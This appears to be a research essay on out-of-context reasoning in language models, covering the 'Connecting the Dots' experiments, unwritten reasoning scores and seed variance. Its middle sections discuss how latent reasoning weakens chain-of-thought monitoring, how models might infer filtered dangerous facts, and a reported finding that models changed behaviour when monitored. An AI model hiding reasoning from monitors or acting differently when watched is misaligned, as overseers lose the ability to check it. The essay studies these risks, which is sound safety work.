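A plausible reason for the effect is that a model can reproduce one repeated sentence by memorising its words. Three hundred wordings have little in common except the fact they state, so the weight changes that help with all of them are more likely to involve that fact. *Connecting the Dots* followed this example and varied the wording or code in all its tasks, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both fine-tuned on varied data.

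Berglund and colleagues tested whether models act on facts stated outright in the training data, so their results do not show that size helps a model infer a fact that the data only imply.

### How much newer models can do without writing

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old. Wang and colleagues reran two of the tasks on a 2025 model, but in only one size, so their results cannot show whether stronger models fail less. There is better evidence about a related ability, answering without writing down intermediate steps, which OOCR tests require. Newer models can solve much harder problems this way.

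Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, measured this on arithmetic and on fairly easy competition mathematics. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and the model had to give its answer immediately. A typical arithmetic problem was

(77 − (−56)) − (−65 − (⌊(−35 × 23) / 30⌋ × (−68)))

which comes to 2,034 after six operations. For the competition problems, Greenblatt avoided well-known contests because Claude Opus 4.5 answered 80–90% of their problems immediately, regardless of difficulty, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. The set of 907 problems came mostly from American middle-school competitions and obscure Hungarian ones.

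| Model | Arithmetic | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 47.1% |

The arithmetic scores bear directly on the Functions task, where a model has to apply rules such as −5x + 3 without writing. If all six operations in a problem have to succeed, and they succeed independently and equally often, GPT-3.5's score implies a success rate per operation of

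0.067^(1/6) ≈ 64%

and Opus 4.5's implies about 88%. An affine function needs two operations, so GPT-3.5 would calculate it correctly about 40% of the time and Opus 4.5 over 75% of the time. This is a crude estimate, because multiplying by 5 is easier than most of Greenblatt's operations. Still, a newer model would probably get a much clearer training signal from an affine function than GPT-3.5 did.

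The table also shows that GPT-5.1 scores almost the same as GPT-4o, even though it came out a year and a half later and reasons far better in writing. One possible reason is that most of GPT-5.1's progress came from training after pretraining.

That would fit the findings of OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which links the ability to reason without writing to how well the base model predicts text. The usual measure of this is perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

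perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ))

where p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI finds that lower perplexity and some changes in architecture improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models have a different effect, which is that they can give a model more control over what its written reasoning shows.

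The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives further evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning. The correlation doesn't establish the cause, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and to have been trained on more mathematics.

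The largest recent jump comes from GPT-6 Astra, the model that can chain four or five remembered facts. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra, without writing out steps, solved math problems that would take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

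### Does better unwritten reasoning mean better inference?

Better reasoning without written steps should help with OOCR during training, when the model has to derive predictions from a candidate latent, and after training, when it has to connect City 50337 with French food.

But none of these tests measures whether training on scattered examples makes a model learn the latent in the first place. Suppose it learns a latent in 30% of runs and, having learned it, answers a question about it correctly half the time. The overall success rate is

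0.30 × 0.50 = 15%

Raising the second figure to 90% brings the total to 27%. The total can't exceed 30% unless training also improves, however well the model reasons when asked.

A stronger model can do worse with evidence in its prompt than weaker models do after fine-tuning on it. *Connecting the Dots* put training documents from Locations into the prompt of GPT-4o, a newer model than the ones it fine-tuned. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 had done with such prompts, but still worse than models fine-tuned on the data. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a prompt held at most 200 examples and fine-tuning used thousands.

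Perplexity might seem to offer a more direct link. A model that has inferred a hidden fact can predict the documents that depend on it slightly better, so a model with lower perplexity may have inferred more such facts. This is probably true of facts that affect a great deal of text. For a rare fact, the effect is far too small to measure. Imagine that a fact saves the model 3 bits in each of 1,000 documents, in a collection of 10 trillion tokens. The average saving is

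3,000 / 10¹³ = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits per token

Two models could have almost the same perplexity even if only one had inferred a fact that rarely comes up in text. Dangerous knowledge that a developer has filtered out would often be this rare.

Greenblatt's results suggest a simple way to test whether unwritten reasoning is the bottleneck for a particular latent. Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems rose from 45.2% to 51.0% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem, and repeating the problem five times helped about as much. Telling the model that the numbers would follow, without including them, made almost no difference, so the gain came from the extra text itself. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no measurable gain from either the added numbers or the repetition.

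An experimenter could also repeat a reflection question in the prompt. If a fine-tuned model defines f correctly more often when the question appears five times, it has learned something about f that it could not fully work out from a single reading. The test needs a model that benefits from repetition. The open-weight model Qwen3 235B would be a candidate, since repeating the competition problems raised its score from 31.6% to 35.8%. A lack of improvement would be weaker evidence, because the model might have learned f and still be unable to report it.

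### The 2024 safety judgement

In 2024, *Connecting the Dots* concluded that the models of the time were "unlikely to exhibit this ability in safety-relevant contexts". It gave two reasons: performance varied widely and depended on the prompt, especially for complex latents, and a realistic case would require much more complex reasoning than the paper's tasks did. That judgement was reasonable for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it does not necessarily hold for the models of late 2026.

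The second reason is much weaker now. GPT-3.5 solved 6.7% of Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, and the best models of 2025 solved about half. Astra does much better than earlier models on harder mathematics. Models may now be able to solve cases that they couldn't in 2024 because too many unwritten steps were needed.

Better mental arithmetic does not show that models have become more reliable at inference from training data. Models newer than GPT-4, including the smaller Qwen3 models, still fail to infer some latents. Models can also infer latents without being prompted to. One model that learned old bird names began to act as if it lived in the nineteenth century, although no code name or question pointed it to that latent. Developers would want to know about this kind of unintended inference even if the latent were harmless.

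Realistic training data also differ from the data in all these experiments. *Connecting the Dots* points out that the many irrelevant documents in pretraining text could make inference harder, while the variety of the text could make it easier. The results on paraphrases support the second possibility, but only for facts that appear in many wordings. Safety tests are a good example, since papers, news stories and forum posts repeatedly describe the same ones. A model could learn a lot about them without inferring anything unstated. Berglund and colleagues were worried about this case, which is much easier for a model than reconstructing a fact that a developer has removed.

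凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found that models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether they were being monitored. One would expect this from a model that had learned about such tests, but it is weak evidence of inference from training data, because the prompt may reveal the monitoring.

Whether a model can infer a removed fact depends largely on how the remaining hints fit together. If hundreds of documents all point to one familiar answer, as the distances point to Paris, it would be unwise to assume that a current model will miss it. GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time, and the stronger models that have replaced it have no published scores on the same test. There is still reason to expect difficulty when a model must assemble a laboratory procedure from several separately inferred pieces, because models have failed two-step questions about newly learned facts. However,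 most of those models were small or date from 2024.

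## How much depends on the run, the code name and the training settings?

In the Functions task, GPT-3.5 wrote a correct definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time but almost never wrote one for x + 5. Both functions shift the input by a small constant and had about the same number of training examples. It seems unlikely that GPT-3.5 has a concept of subtracting 1 but not of adding 5, or that adding 5 takes a stronger model, so the contrast may come from details of the experiment that have little to do with the latent.

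### x + 5 and x − 1

*Connecting the Dots* suggests three possible causes: trouble putting the exact constant into words, unlucky code names, and noise. When asked about x + 5, the models often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, so they had apparently learned that the function adds a small number. The researchers could not say why 5 would be harder to state than 1, but they mention tokenization, pretraining data and interference from the other functions as possible reasons. The models have no general problem with constants, since they could define even x + 883 when every function in the set added or subtracted a number. In the main experiment, only four of the 19 functions were of that kind.

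The code names in Functions were six random lowercase letters. With some names, the models gave answers such as `<function pyalvt at 0x1055e2588>`, which is what Python displays when a program prints a function itself instead of its output. The researchers suspected that names starting with "py" caused this. However, in the online discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, one of the researchers later posted 21 answers from a run in which the function 1.75x had the code name xftybj. Six had this form and three were blank.

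The instruction at the start of each conversation may have contributed more to the failure than the name did. The model was instructed to act as a Python interpreter and respond to code with the exact output. The instruction for Parity Learning was almost the same, but added that the model should answer natural-language questions normally. Without that addition, a model that had learned the function perfectly might still have printed it the way an interpreter would, and scored zero.

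Every run drew new code names, so bad names would cause scattered failures. If a fifth of all names were bad, the chance that x + 5 got a bad one in all ten runs would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Bad names can therefore lower a function's average across runs, but they can hardly explain an average close to zero.

Noise could explain it more easily than one might expect. Suppose that all 19 functions were equally hard, and that each had a one-in-three chance of success in each run, independently. A given function would fail in all ten runs with probability (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7%. The chance that at least one of the 19 would do so is

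1 − (1 − 0.017)¹⁹ ≈ 28%

The researchers also chose x + 5 after seeing the results, so its total failure is only weak evidence that the function is special. The near misses don't show whether it is, because a run that happened to learn the constant badly would also produce them.

### What changed from one run to the next

The number of runs differed a lot between tasks, and so did the things that the researchers changed from run to run.

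| Task | GPT-3.5 runs | GPT-4 runs | What changed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 10 | 5 | Code names, known cities, wording, order of examples |
| Coins | 24 | 8 | Which coin had which bias, and whether the bias was 0.7 or 0.8 |
| Functions | 10 | 0 | Code names, training examples |
| Mixture of Functions | 20 | 10 | Pair of functions, training examples |
| Parity Learning | 10 | 5 | Code names, training examples |

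There were also ten Parity Learning runs on each of the two Llama 3 models.

Changing the names and data is sensible if the aim is to show that an ability does not depend on one lucky name. The drawback is that nobody can say why a particular run failed. If names, data and the randomness of training affect the score independently, their variances add up:

σ²(runs) = σ²(names) + σ²(data) + σ²(training)

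The published error bars show only the total variation, so describing the results as varying "between seeds" would wrongly imply that nothing else changed.

Isolating the randomness of training requires holding everything else fixed. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), errors seemed to fall steadily as the training set grew, based on one run per dataset size. The trend vanished when the researchers repeated every size with three new seeds on the same data. One step of the original trend had been statistically significant, but that calculation accounted only for variation from the choice of test items. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) finds that the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling variation that researchers usually report.

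Training runs with the same seed can still give different results. In *AQLoRA* (2026), three runs with one seed varied about as much as six runs with different seeds (standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.25 percentage points), because the training software did not make its calculations exactly repeatable. In the same paper, one method looked far less consistent than another after three runs each, but a fourth run of each removed most of the difference.

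For the functions, an experimenter could train several models in which x + 5 and x − 1 swap code names and everything else stays fixed. The name would be the cause if the failures moved with it, and the function would be the cause if they stayed with x + 5 across runs.

### Adapters, layers and learning rates

The choice of layers made a much larger difference when Wang and colleagues trained Gemma on Functions and Locations. Gemma showed almost no OOCR with adapters on all layers, but with an adapter on a single layer it did well on the function 3x + 2 for a range of early and middle layers. For Tokyo, only layers 14 to 16 gave a clear effect. Anyone who had tried only all-layer adapters would have concluded that Gemma could not infer these latents.

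The researchers think the smaller adapter probably avoids overfitting, which means fitting the particular training examples instead of the pattern behind them. This is plausible because a larger adapter has more room to memorise a function's outputs, and the all-layer version adapts 138 matrices (three in each of 46 layers) while the single-layer version adapts one. But a larger adapter is not always worse, since on risky choices the all-layer adapters did about as well as the best single-layer ones.

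Comparing how well the two models predict new distances from Tokyo would help to test this. If the all-layer model did worse than the single-layer model, overfitting would be a good explanation. If it did equally well, it would be more likely that the model had stored the latent where it could not be used to answer other questions, as Qwen3 did with preferences in late layers.

Choosing the best layer by its test score favours the single-layer method, because the best of about 40 noisy scores will look good even if no layer works well. But luck is unlikely to explain the Tokyo result, because the three successful layers are adjacent.

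Five runs on one function produced dissimilar steering vectors, which also shows that training does not lead every run to the same solution. Solutions that predict the training data equally well may differ in what else they let the model do.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can also turn a success into an apparent failure. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) tested models on problems that required combining skills, and counted a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts was right. Full fine-tuning solved 20.4% of the problems. Two runs with a rank-32 adapter solved 17.4% and 17.8%, but a run with a quarter of their learning rate solved 4.8%. The paper attributes the low score to too little learning in the available steps.

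*Connecting the Dots* used widely different training settings across tasks. OpenAI's service lets users multiply its default learning rate, and the researchers chose a multiplier for each task.

| Task | GPT-3.5 version | Learning-rate multiplier | Examples per step | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0125 | 10 | 32 | 1 |
| Coins | 1106 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Functions | 0613 | 8 | 64 | 1 |
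| Mixture of Functions | 0613 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Parity Learning | 0125 | 10 | 64 | 1 |

Differences in training settings make results harder to compare between tasks. The mixture runs used a quarter of the Functions runs' learning-rate multiplier and a sixteenth as many examples per step. Training lasted long enough for the mixture models to learn their training task almost perfectly, but other settings might have made the latent easier for them to report.

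The best setting may also differ from one latent to another. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) studies a related effect, in which a model picks up another model's preferences from training data that seem unrelated to them. The effect grows and then shrinks as the adapter's rank increases. For Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Someone who compared the two only at rank 8 might have concluded that the eagle preference is harder to learn.

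### Help from the prompt

The same study found that the effect largely disappeared when the opening instruction in the test differed from the one in training. *Connecting the Dots* always used the same opening instruction in training and testing, except in Coins, which had none. It is therefore unclear how much of the inference would remain in an ordinary conversation with the fine-tuned model.

The researchers also helped the models in other ways. In most tasks, they wrote the training data as Python code because this had worked better in early experiments. For Coins, they tried many versions of the free-form question and kept the one that seemed to work slightly better. The redacted document before the mixture questions normally showed three inputs, but it showed only one for the question about the largest or smallest output, because more inputs tended to lower the score.

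Such choices are reasonable for testing whether an ability exists at all, but the success rates can't be expected to hold for questions the researchers had not tuned. Failure on one badly worded question also doesn't show that the model learned nothing.

### How little ten runs can rule out

Suppose a run counts as a success if the model usually states the latent correctly. If three of ten runs succeed, the estimated success rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The model might therefore infer the latent in only a few runs or in most of them.

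If no run succeeds, the question is how high the true success rate q could still be. Setting the chance that all n runs fail, (1 − q)ⁿ, to 5% gives the upper limit

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all failures | Upper limit on the success rate | Where this number of runs occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | GPT-4 on each pair in the mixture |
| 2 | 78% | GPT-3.5 on each pair in the mixture |
| 5 | 45% | GPT-4 on Locations and Parity Learning |
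| 10 | 26% | GPT-3.5 on each function |
| 59 | 5% | None of these tasks |

The error bars in *Connecting the Dots* cover variation between runs, which many papers leave out. But the researchers calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed runs. If all ten runs score zero, every new sample also averages zero, so the error bar has no width even though ten runs can easily miss a rare success.

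### What an average of 50% can hide

When ten training runs average 50% accuracy, the best way to recover the latent depends on how the runs differ. If each model answers correctly half the time, asking any one model repeatedly would probably reveal the latent, as long as its wrong answers varied. If five models always answer correctly and five never do, asking a failed model again won't help, but training another might. If runs split this way, a developer who trains a single model on filtered data has an even chance of getting one that has fully inferred the removed fact.

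The width of the error bar can help to tell these cases apart. When the average is m, the standard deviation between runs can be at most

√(m(1 − m))

It reaches this limit only if every run scores either 0% or 100%. If five of ten runs score 0% and the other five score 100%, the 90% interval is roughly 50 ± 26%. If all ten scored between 45% and 55%, the interval would be at most about ± 3%.

This works only for a single latent. GPT-3.5's score of 56% for naming the hidden city is an average over five cities as well as ten runs. If every run recognised the same three cities and never the other two, all ten would score 60%, and the error bar would make the models look moderately good at every city.

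### When only the seed differs

In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers of each size, changing only the random seed, to see how results were distributed across runs. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

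As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. With one run per size, the ability could seem to appear at a particular size, although some smaller models already had it. One-layer models added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly but never managed longer ones, at any width tested. If 200 runs all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1.5%, which is much better evidence of a real limit than ten failures.

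Another experiment trained transformers to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order, and the test used sentences for which the two rules give different results. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the word-order rule. Averaging the scores would have hidden that the larger models applied a rule consistently and the smaller ones did not.

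In the Functions task, a model can similarly either learn the rule or memorise the outputs. This could be one reason why GPT-3.5's runs were good at prediction but differed so much in whether they could define a function.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They made 80 copies, reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each to random values, and trained them on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, some copies never learned to answer in the right format and scored close to zero, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies learned the format. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B learned it consistently at 10%.

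More data and a larger model thus both made failed runs rarer. GPT-4 might also have outscored GPT-3.5 because fewer of its runs failed, without doing any better in the successful ones. Average scores are not enough to tell whether this happened.

The split also appeared in the models' loss on the test questions, so it is not just a product of marking answers right or wrong. Their loss on the pretraining data showed no split, so runs that look alike in training can still differ sharply on a new kind of test.

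These models were trained from scratch or with some layers reset, which probably makes runs differ more than ordinary fine-tuning does. But fine-tuning an intact model can also produce large differences. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama-2 with four seeds on data in which 40% of the labels were wrong. The results varied so widely that the paper describes the model as close to a threshold, where the seed can determine whether it withstands the errors or collapses. OOCR may depend on the seed in a similar way when a model can barely infer the latent.

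### What a claim of failure has to report

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because repeating runs is expensive. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) did not use several seeds for its 104 combinations because of the cost, and acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates leave out much of the variation between fine-tuning runs.

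Researchers who can do more runs should publish the individual scores. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) is a good example. It compares LoRA with full fine-tuning over 15 seeds and tests whether LoRA's averages are lower because the typical run is worse or because a few runs are very bad. The typical run was worse, since at least 76% of each gap remained after the researchers dropped the best and worst fifth of the runs, and on one model, ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst run with full fine-tuning.

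A paper that says a model cannot infer a latent should report at least the following:

- the score of every run on every latent, and the upper limit on the success rate if all runs failed
- whether the code names, the data or only the seed changed between runs
- how well each run predicted new examples of the training task
- which layers, adapter ranks and learning rates the researchers tried, and whether the same model inferred a comparable latent under any of them
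- which questions they asked, with near misses, refusals and answers in the wrong format counted separately

The ten published runs for x + 5 suggest that GPT-3.5 would probably learn to define the function in fewer than about a quarter of runs with the same settings and question. This result applies only to the settings that the researchers tried.
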